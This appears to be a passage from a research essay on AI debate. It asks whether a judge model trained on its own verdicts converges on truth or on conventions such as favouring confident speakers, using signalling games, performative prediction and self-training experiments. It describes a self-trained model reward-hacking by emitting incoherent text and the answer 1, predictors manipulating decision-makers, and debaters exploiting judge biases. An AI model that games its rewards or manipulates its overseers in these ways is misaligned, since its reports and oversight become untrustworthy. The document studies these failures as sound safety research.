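Off-target conventions are harder to spot. Suppose the judge always rules for the debater who sounds more confident. Its verdicts carry information, and they are true in a language where "Alice is right" means that Alice sounded more confident than Bob. If debaters with the true answer happen to sound more confident in 70% of debates, the judge will be right 70% of the time, much like an honest judge of modest ability. Swapping the speaking order will not expose the convention. But the debaters have an incentive to learn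 to sound confident whichever answer they defend, and as they do, the judge's accuracy could fall towards 50% without any change in its rule. Reversing the verdicts would not help, because the rule never depended on the truth.

### Who coordinates with whom

Debaters have opposing goals, unlike the players in Lewis's theory, who mostly want the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his 1975 account as one in which "a common interest in communication" sustains the convention, and the debaters, Alice and Bob, do not have that common interest.

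Lewis describes people who dress like the majority but hope that a few others will wear the wrong clothes, so that they can sneer at them. Everyone dressing alike is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing only his own clothes. But Lewis denies that it is a convention, because some people would be happier if someone else dressed differently. Alice would likewise be happier if Bob argued badly, so by Lewis's definition the debaters have no convention with each other.

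The judge, however, can have a convention with the source of its labels. Two copies of a judge that are each rewarded for agreeing with the other are like two people who want to meet and do not care where. Any rule works if both copies apply it, and each does worse if it alone switches to another. If an older, frozen copy supplies the labels, only the newer judge has to adapt. If the current judge supplies its own labels, its rule can drift, because there is no second party to coordinate with. The judge then has no strict preference for the rule it follows, so Lewis's definition no longer applies.

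*Convention for One Thought* (2026) regards Lewis's account as arguably still the received view. It argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate the person's past and future selves. If that is right, a judge that learns from its own earlier verdicts can have a convention by itself.

Earlier verdicts may not settle what the rule is, though. In one of Lewis's examples, I telephoned you yesterday, we were cut off, and I rang back. Today you telephone me and we are cut off again. Following yesterday's precedent could mean that I ring back again, or that the original caller does, which is now you. A judge whose past winners were all confident and correct faces the same ambiguity when it first meets a confident debater who is wrong. Lewis thinks people manage to coordinate because the same analogies tend to stand out to them.

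A debater gains by learning the judge's rule, but the judge does not gain from this if it is rewarded only for matching its labels.

### What rivalry can remove

Rivalry does rule out collusion between debaters. Lewis describes a few firms that dominate a market and keep their prices in line through a tacit understanding. Although they compete, they can have a convention at their customers' expense because they all profit from it. Debaters divide a fixed reward, so going easy on each other could not benefit them both.

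The judge's own rule is less vulnerable to competition between the debaters. Suppose Bob notices that the judge favours confident speakers. He can object that Alice's confidence proves nothing, but this helps him only if the judge's rule already gives weight to such objections. If it does not, he is better off sounding more confident than Alice. Competition then makes the debaters better at exploiting the rule without pushing the judge to change it, as in the early runs by Kenton and colleagues, where Bob's critiques kept getting longer.

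Rivalry between debaters is more useful when the judge already responds to some errors, because each debater then has a reason to look for those errors in the other's case. The verdict can then depend on facts that the judge would not have found alone. The benefit depends on which errors the judge recognises, and self-referential training does not protect the judge's ability to recognise them.

### Babbling

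Even a listener who cares about the truth may learn nothing from a speaker with different interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis of this problem in 1982. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* explains that their analysis applies to cases such as chicks that exaggerate their hunger to get extra food. In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's words do not depend on the facts and the listener ignores them. When the speaker can say anything without penalty, such an equilibrium always exists, even if the speaker and listener want the same thing. When their interests are far enough apart, it is the only kind of equilibrium.

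Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues give a numerical example in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. The state is high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6. The receiver gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the act that fits the state. The sender gets 1 whenever the receiver chooses High. If the receiver chooses Low, the sender gets 0.8 in the low state and 0 in the high state.

If the sender is honest and the receiver believes the signal, the sender earns 0.88 on average and the receiver earns 1. But the sender could earn 1 by always sending the signal for High. A receiver who expects this will ignore the signal and always choose Low, so the sender earns 0.48 and the receiver earns 0.6. Both earn less than they would under honesty, but the only equilibria are of this kind.

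Debaters have an even stronger incentive to mislead, because they get nothing for losing a debate they deserved to lose. The bare claim "My answer is true" therefore gives the judge no information, since both sides will make it. Debate is supposed to escape babbling by giving the judge statements it can check and an opponent who can answer them, and by making false claims harder to defend. In the example, babbling lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.4, so a judge that cares about truth also has a reason to avoid it, but a judge that supplies its own labels has no such reason.

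### Which equilibria learning reaches

Lewis assumed rational players who could reason about each other's expectations. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how Brian Skyrms replaced them with players shaped by natural selection or simple learning, which is closer to how models learn. The usual equation, called the replicator dynamics, is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [*W*(*S*ᵢ) − *W*(*S*)],

where *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *S*ᵢ, *W*(*S*ᵢ) is the average payoff of that strategy, and *W*(*S*) is the average across the population. Strategies that do better than average spread. The equation also describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning, so the results have some bearing on training.

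With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, learning almost always leads to a signalling system. Huttegger and colleagues describe a version in which the sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state and the receiver has one for each signal. The players draw balls to choose their moves, and after each success they add another ball of the colour they drew. This process reaches a signalling system with probability one, but it doesn't favour either of the two possible systems.

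The guarantee disappears when one state is more common than the other, because some starting points then lead to pooling. Skyrms writes in *Signals* that pooling becomes more likely as the difference in frequency grows, although the players lose less from it. A debate training set in which most true answers are "no" would carry a similar risk, even if the judge had an answer key.

It also disappears when there are more than two states. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) characterises the imperfect arrangements in which the replicator dynamics can get stuck. Suppose there are three states and three signals. The sender uses signals 1 and 2 for state 1, and signal 3 for both states 2 and 3. The receiver always takes signal 3 to mean state 2, so the players succeed in only two of the three states. Using signal 2 for state 3 would fix this,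 but the receiver takes signal 2 to mean state 1, which is correct as long as the sender uses it often enough for state 1. An earlier version of the work, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006), shows that such a system cannot have both an unused signal and a state that the receiver never infers, because the players could then use the idle signal to improve without losing anything.

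A debate judge could fall into something like what game theorists call partial pooling, where the same signal is used for different situations. For example, if arguments can be sound, subtly flawed or badly flawed, the judge and debaters might learn to treat the first two alike. The judge would still reject badly flawed arguments, and so would pass easy tests. Simulations in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* suggest that penalties for failure and some kinds of random variation make partial pooling less likely.

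Players who are still learning can also communicate better than they would in equilibrium. In the example of the sender who always wants High, Huttegger and colleagues found that a small population with rare mutations spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly and 19% in equilibrium, although perfect signalling is not an equilibrium of the game. The advantage shrank as the population grew. When the players' interests are completely opposed, their strategies may never settle, and signals can carry some information while each side keeps adapting to the other.

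All these results assume that at least the receiver is rewarded for choosing acts that suit the actual state of the world. Even then, signals may convey only part of the truth. Self-referential training removes that reward, so the judge is closer to a player who is rewarded only for agreeing with someone else.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used exactly that payoff in an experiment on language models, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They formed populations of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy saw a record of its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention a wider population.

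The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, all the copies settled on a single letter. Every model except Llama 2 had done so by the fifteenth round of interactions across the population. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 copies also reached agreement. Copies that could choose from the whole alphabet did too, settling on A, which individual copies already preferred.

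The result was more surprising when the copies could choose only Q or M. On their first move, copies of all four models picked the two letters about equally often, and the payoffs were the same for both letters. But M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how the models responded to their early history. A copy of Llama 3.1 that played M and then Q, without matching its partner either time, returned to M 84.8% of the time. A copy that played Q and then M, also without a match, returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this accumulated as the copies interacted.

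The payoffs favored neither Q nor M, just as they favor neither honest judging nor its mirror image, so the models' own dispositions determined which letter they settled on. Such dispositions could help honesty if models lean towards it. It also means a judge could look unbiased when developers test it alone and still develop a bias through repeated interaction.

The researchers then started populations with full agreement on one letter and added committed copies that always played the other. The number needed to overturn the convention varied widely:

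| Model | Population | Committed copies needed to overturn M | Committed copies needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Populations of Llama 3.1 that began with Q switched to M without any committed copies. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a human experiment that supported a threshold of about 25%.

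These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they adapted by reading their recent history, whereas training would change a judge's parameters. The letters they used were also neither true nor false. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how many outside labels a judge would need, although such labels, like the committed copies, do not change to fit everyone else. The amount of pressure needed depended on both the model and the convention, and this may carry over to judges. One committed copy in 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, but moving it back took six.

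## Performative prediction: training a judge on labels its own verdicts create

In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they all withdraw their money. Anyone who checks the rumour afterwards will find that it was correct.

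Predictive models can also change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank responds by charging a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Self-referential training is an extreme case, since the judge's verdict becomes the label that the judge then learns to predict.

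### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once a model with parameters *θ* is in use, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss, or error, on an example *z*. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

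*θ*ₛ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

The data stay fixed while the search compares other models. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce:

*θ*ₒ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Now the data change with each candidate, so a model can also lower its loss by making the world easier to predict.

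Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Overstating the chance makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which slightly more than offsets the inaccuracy. The expected squared error falls from 0.2006 at the stable forecast to 0.2000 at the optimal one.

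A consistent judging rule that supplies all its own labels has zero loss, so it is both performatively stable and performatively optimal.

### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest version, which they call repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them, and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged.

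Whether the procedure reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how strongly the model affects its data. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most *ε* times that distance.

- The strong convexity *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger value pins down the best fit more firmly.

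- The smoothness *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, because each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is less than one.

If the sensitivity reaches or exceeds *γ*/*β*, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable point, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. With retraining, the model's prediction therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

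A judge that learns only from its own verdicts falls just outside the guarantee. For squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the guarantee requires a sensitivity below 1. Suppose the judge gives Alice a probability of winning and its verdicts follow that probability. Raising the probability by 0.1 raises the share of labels that name Alice by 0.1, so the sensitivity is exactly 1. Retraining then returns whichever judge it started with, so it is no longer guaranteed to reach the same judge from every starting point.

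Later work extends the guarantee to cases where the model affects its data in any way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a learning algorithm will reach performative stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on results about stable mixtures, in which developers draw a model at random from a set for each prediction. Stability is useful to a bank that wants its forecasts to match what happens to its borrowers. A judge that writes all its own labels can easily reach stability, but this gives no information about whether its verdicts are true.

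### A judge that supplies some of its own labels

Real training would probably mix the judge's verdicts with some outside labels. The following invented example shows that the outcome depends on how the judge turns its probabilities into verdicts.

Suppose a judge faces one yes/no question whose true answer has the value *t* = 1. The judge currently assigns probability *p* to the true answer. A share *a* of the training labels comes from its own verdicts, and the rest are always correct. In each round, developers refit the judge to these labels, and its new probability for the true answer is the share of labels that name that answer.

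Suppose the judge draws its verdicts at random, naming the true answer with probability *p*. The next probability is then

*p*′ = *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*).

Rearranging gives 1 − *p*′ = *a*(1 − *p*), so the error, 1 − *p*, is multiplied by *a* in each round. Truth is the only fixed point unless *a* = 1, in which case every value of *p* is fixed. Even if 90% of the labels come from the judge and it starts at *p* = 0.1, *p* passes 0.5 after six rounds and 0.95 after 28.

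Now suppose the judge always names the side it considers likelier. At *p* = 0.1, all its verdicts are false. If *a* = 0.9, 10% of the labels are true, so retraining keeps *p* at 0.1. More generally, retraining moves any judge that starts with *p* below one half to *p* = 1 − *a*. If more than half of the labels come from the judge (*a* > 1/2), this value is also below one half, so the judge's verdicts remain false.

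| Round | Verdicts drawn at random, *a* = 0.9 | Likelier side wins, *a* = 0.9 | Likelier side wins, *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge in the middle column would seem to perform reasonably well to developers who did not know which labels were true, because it gives the false answer a probability of 90% and 90% of its labels agree. It learned from the outside labels to give the true answer the other 10%, but those labels never change its verdict.

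Naming the likelier side helps a judge that starts above one half, because it reaches *p* = 1 in a single round. But the rule moves judges faster towards the side they already favoured, whether or not that side is correct. The guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues also stops applying for every *a* above zero, because a share *a* of the labels changes at once when *p* crosses one half, so the effect has no finite sensitivity.

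Majority votes lie between the two cases. If each self-generated label is the majority of three verdicts drawn at random, a false state can sustain itself once *a* reaches 8/9. With *a* = 0.9, a judge that starts below *p* = 1/3 settles at 1/6, and one that starts above 1/3 converges to the truth. Larger votes behave more like always naming the likelier side, and the threshold for *a* falls towards one half. Using more verdicts per label makes each label less random, but it also makes it harder for the judge to escape a false answer.

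### Why optimising the score favours certainty

Under full self-reference with randomly drawn verdicts, retraining leaves every probability where it is. A judge that optimises its score while taking its effect on the labels into account will not treat them all equally. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the outcome has the stated probability *p*, the expected loss is

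*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 at 0 or 1. A judge therefore scores best when it is certain of either answer, and worst when it honestly reports uncertainty about a hard question.

The Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. That property depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when this assumption fails, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

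Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse the problem more fully in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write *f*(*p*) for the probability the expert assigns to an event after reporting *p*. An honest report is a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. They prove that under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring reports were an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

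One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% forecast, which keeps the bank fairly safe, scores the same as the 90% forecast, which probably destroys it. A forecast of 100% scores better than all three, because the chance of a run is then 94.6% and the expected loss is 0.054.

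Repeated retraining behaves differently in this example because it holds the outcomes fixed while improving the forecast. It moves down to 10% when it starts from 55%, and up to 90% when it starts from 65%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such methods could be safer because the starting point determines which fixed point the model reaches, so the model does not choose one to improve its score. For a debate judge, the fixed point would therefore depend on what the judge believed before self-referential training began.

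Ordinary training might not produce a judge that exploits its influence on the labels, since developers need not pass gradients through that influence. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways it could happen anyway. A model could learn to search over possible predictions and compare the scores they would bring. Selection could favour such models, for example if developers train a population of judges and keep the ones with the best scores. A model trained only on historical data could also start exploiting its influence once it recognises that it has some. Even without these, a reward of 1 for each matched label pushes the judge towards certainty, because it is not a proper scoring rule. This happens even when the labels are fixed, as with the 70/30 judge earlier.

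A different scoring rule can improve accuracy. For events with two outcomes, such as a debate verdict, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the expert's best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided the expert's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the reward for accuracy must vary enormously across the range of probabilities. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half.

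But none of these rules would lead a fully self-referential judge to the truth. Its verdicts follow whatever probability it states, so *f*(*p*) = *p* everywhere and every report counts as accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the expected score of an accurate report is a convex function of *p* for every proper scoring rule. The score is therefore highest at one end of the range, whether or not that end is true.

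### Scoring predictors against each other

To counter manipulation, Hudson proposes having two or more predictors compete for accuracy, an arrangement that resembles debate. In his setting, a decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one.

He starts with a known example of how a single predictor can mislead. The decision-maker wants a certain outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If the predictor claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes action 2, which is worse but more predictable, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

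Hudson's joint scoring rule subtracts the rivals' average score from each predictor's own:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ) over the other predictors,

where *s* is a proper scoring rule and every term refers to the action taken. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action would raise everyone's score equally, so the gain cancels out. A predictor can only get ahead by being more accurate about the action that the decision-maker takes. Hudson proves that suitable decision rules then lead to the best action in every equilibrium, with honest predictions about it. He also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this.

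Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. They became accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under the joint rule, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that networks had learned earlier. The theory assumes that all the predictors know the same facts, and Hudson leaves tests in realistic settings to future work.

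The remedy only partly carries over to debate judges. In Hudson's setting, the world determines what happens once somebody has acted, so an accurate prediction describes something outside the predictors. If two judges instead each state a probability that Alice wins, and the label is drawn using the average of the two, their expected Brier losses are always equal because the average is equally far from both probabilities. Under the joint rule, both judges then expect a score of zero whatever they say, so they no longer have an incentive to be certain, but they have no incentive to be right either.

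### Models trained on their own majority votes

Researchers have tested this kind of feedback without using debates. In many experiments, they train a model on mathematics problems and reward it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which is the case *a* = 1 with a large vote. They measure its accuracy against an answer key that is not used in training.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics. At each training step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the majority answer to each problem served as the label for that problem. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with correct answers as the labels. They tested both versions on competition problems that neither had trained on.

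For a while, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the self-trained model matched the best accuracy of the model trained on correct answers. On all three, its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, its accuracy rose at a similar rate to the other model's until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps. Then it collapsed, while the other model kept improving.

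The reward jumped just as accuracy began to fall, because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree. After 1,200 steps it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. All 32 solutions agreed, so they all earned the full reward. This convention is uninformative, like that of a judge that always names the first speaker as the winner. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it is an optimal policy under the reward they used.

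*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similarly sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on majority votes. Checking the answers against those given to rephrased versions of the same questions kept accuracy stable. This makes the shortcut harder to find but does not remove it, since a model that answers 1 to every question would still pass the check.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that whether a model improved with such supervision depended on what it had learned beforehand. Qwen models with extensive mathematical pretraining improved on mathematics and science without correct labels, while Llama models generally did not. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a small Llama model could also learn without correct labels. Similarly, whether a judge improves by training on its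 own verdicts could depend on how well it evaluates arguments before that training starts.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. Holding back 1% of DAPO with correct answers was enough to show when to stop training. Taking majority votes from the original model, rather than the one in training, kept accuracy stable at a similar level. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for three full passes through the data. About 90% of the model's answers to those problems already agreed with each other, so a shortcut could add little reward. This third method fits debate poorly, because debate is meant to help with questions the judge finds hard.

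### Scattered errors and shared errors

If each question were separate, as in the illustration above, training on majority votes could only make a model more certain of its most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which the probability of that answer converges to 1 whether or not it is correct. Accuracy could then rise only as far as the accuracy of the model's initial majority votes. If those votes were more accurate than single answers, accuracy would never fall below where it started.

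Neither limit holds in practice, because a language model uses the same parameters for every question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 problems. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

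Their explanation is that a problem's own label has almost no effect on the model's answer to it. In the models they measured, that label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answer, and the rest of the batch accounted for the remainder. Correct labels tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong labels push in many different directions and mostly cancel out, unless the same rule produced them all.

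Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and comparing the direction of the resulting update with the correct direction. A value of 1 means the two directions match, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct direction. The shared rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right.

| Labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
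|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors from the shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors from the shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

If a judge's mistakes are scattered, learning from its own verdicts may do little harm at first and could even correct some of them. But if it favours confident speakers or long speeches, its mistakes follow a shared rule and add up. An off-target convention consists entirely of these systematic mistakes. Wilson and colleagues also tested a learned reward model, which is closer to a debate judge than a majority vote is, and its agreement was 0.98. The shortfall is small but larger than sampling error would explain, and they attribute it to the reward model preferring the same kinds of answer on every problem.

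Even with errors cancelling, training on majority votes worked less well than training on correct answers. On a standard set of 500 test problems, it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps, while training on correct answers reached 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions were unrelated. Wilson and colleagues also disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about labels from the original model. They found that these labels provided much less of the correct update than fresh votes did, although both sets were about equally accurate. A frozen source of labels therefore looks safer over a long run but less useful at the start.

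Twenty steps may be too few to show a collapse. At 256 problems per step, the model had worked through about 5,100 problems, while the model that collapsed on DAPO had worked through between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked. The randomness of the first model's answers had already begun to rise sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed.

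## Focal points: whether truth is the convention that training would pick

People often choose the same option even when their payoffs give them no reason to prefer it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two could not talk first. Any place and time would work if both people chose it, but the most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning that it stands out to both people and each expects it to stand out to the other. If truth stands out in this way to a judge and to the source of its labels, self-referential training could settle on honest judging even though the rewards do not favour it.

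### From 7 to 1

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked two groups of people the same questions. One group could write any answer, while the other tried to match the answers of an unseen partner. When asked for a boy's name, about 9% of the first group wrote "John", compared with 50% of the second. When asked for a positive number, about 11% of the first group wrote 7, their most common answer, while 40% of the second group wrote 1.

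Economists explain the switch from 7 to 1 by distinguishing several kinds of salience. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses these distinctions to sort the reasons players give for their choices. An answer has primary salience if it is the first to come to mind, and secondary salience if a player expects it to come to the other player's mind. It has Schelling salience if it is an obvious choice for anyone trying to coordinate. The number 1 is the smallest positive whole number, so even people who prefer 7 can easily single it out.

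A judge could make a similar switch. By default it might name the debater it thinks is right, but if it is rewarded for matching another judge, it might do better to name whoever spoke first.

### The case for truth

The hopeful argument starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining already gives a model concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training only has to bring them out. Two copies of a judge share the same pretraining, so an answer that seems true to one will usually seem true to the other. The debaters expect this and open with answers they can defend as true. The first verdicts, and the labels that come from them, then mostly favour true answers.

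*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* formalizes part of this argument. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns them, and shows that the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description in a code based on that model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best guide available because it has learned from the largest sample of data. But a short description does not guarantee truth, since a convention like "the first speaker always wins" also has a short description.

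Rewarding matches between copies of a judge strengthens whichever verdict is already more common, as with the 70/30 judge earlier, so truth would need only a small initial lead. When truth and confidence point to different winners, training strengthens the honest rule if most copies already rule for the true answer, but it strengthens the habit of ruling for the confident speaker just as much if most copies do that instead. A judge that knows the truth can still learn to rule against it if some other feature is more prominent in these debates.

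### Position, length, confidence and common opinion

Position already attracts language models. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice coordination questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, the chance that two randomly chosen players match is

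Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

The models often matched each other as well as people did, or better, but they relied more on cues such as the order of the options. On the Nottingham questions, where people did clearly better, the models tended to choose central options. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

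Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, so copies of one judge will probably agree on something. Aharon and colleagues also found that instructions can change which option stands out. When told to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat the human results in both cities.

Length and confidence have the advantage that a judge can read them directly from the transcript. If two honest judges are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree in only 58% of debates (0.7² + 0.3²), while two judges who rule for the longer speech agree almost every time. Rewarding agreement would therefore favour length over honest judgement on hard questions, although the gap in agreement would be smaller for copies of one model because they share many of their mistakes. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues preferred longer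 critiques even without a reward for agreement.

Common opinion is harder to distinguish from truth because the two usually coincide. A judge that always sided with the popular answer would pass most tests that use known answers but fail on questions where experts know better than the public. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) uses the term "phony focal points" for shared prejudices and misconceptions that attract votes because everyone expects everyone else to hold them. The resulting equilibrium can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong".

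### Players who want to meet in different places

Schelling thought focal points could work even when the players preferred different outcomes. In one of his informal experiments, two players each chose heads or tails and won money only if they matched. Matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails paid the reverse. Still, 16 of the 22 people playing A and 15 of the 22 playing B chose heads.

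Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found much less coordination. Their players chose between options labelled X and Y. When matching on either option paid both players $5, enough of them chose X that two random players would match 64% of the time. When matching on one option instead paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and matching on the other paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that tossing coins would achieve. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players fail to match because they reason only a few steps ahead about what the other will do.

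Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes improved coordination when both players had the same payoffs but made no difference when their payoffs differed. But Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, found that players could still use labels to coordinate when one stood to get more than the other. Their game separates unequal payoffs from conflict over which option to choose, so the conflict seems the more likely cause of failures to coordinate.

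Debaters have a sharper conflict than any of these players, who all at least wanted to match. Alice and Bob each try to make their own answer the one that stands out to the judge, so it is misleading to say that they meet at the truth.

If the judge and the source of its labels are rewarded only for agreeing, they are like the players with equal payoffs in Crawford and colleagues' experiments, for whom focal points worked well. A judge that also gained from a particular answer winning would lose that advantage.

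### What probes found without labels

The first tests of whether truth stands out inside a language model used contrast-consistent search, a method whose loss any yes/no property of questions can minimise. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a second theorem, which covers imperfect probes. Suppose that, wherever any given probe disagrees with any chosen target rule, we replace each of the probe's probabilities, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), with one minus itself. The probe then follows the target rule on every question, and its loss is unchanged, provided that the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The consistency loss therefore cannot favour truth over other rules at any stage of the search.

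To see what the search would find in practice, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt saying that Alice is an expert on movie reviews and that everyone copies her answers. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

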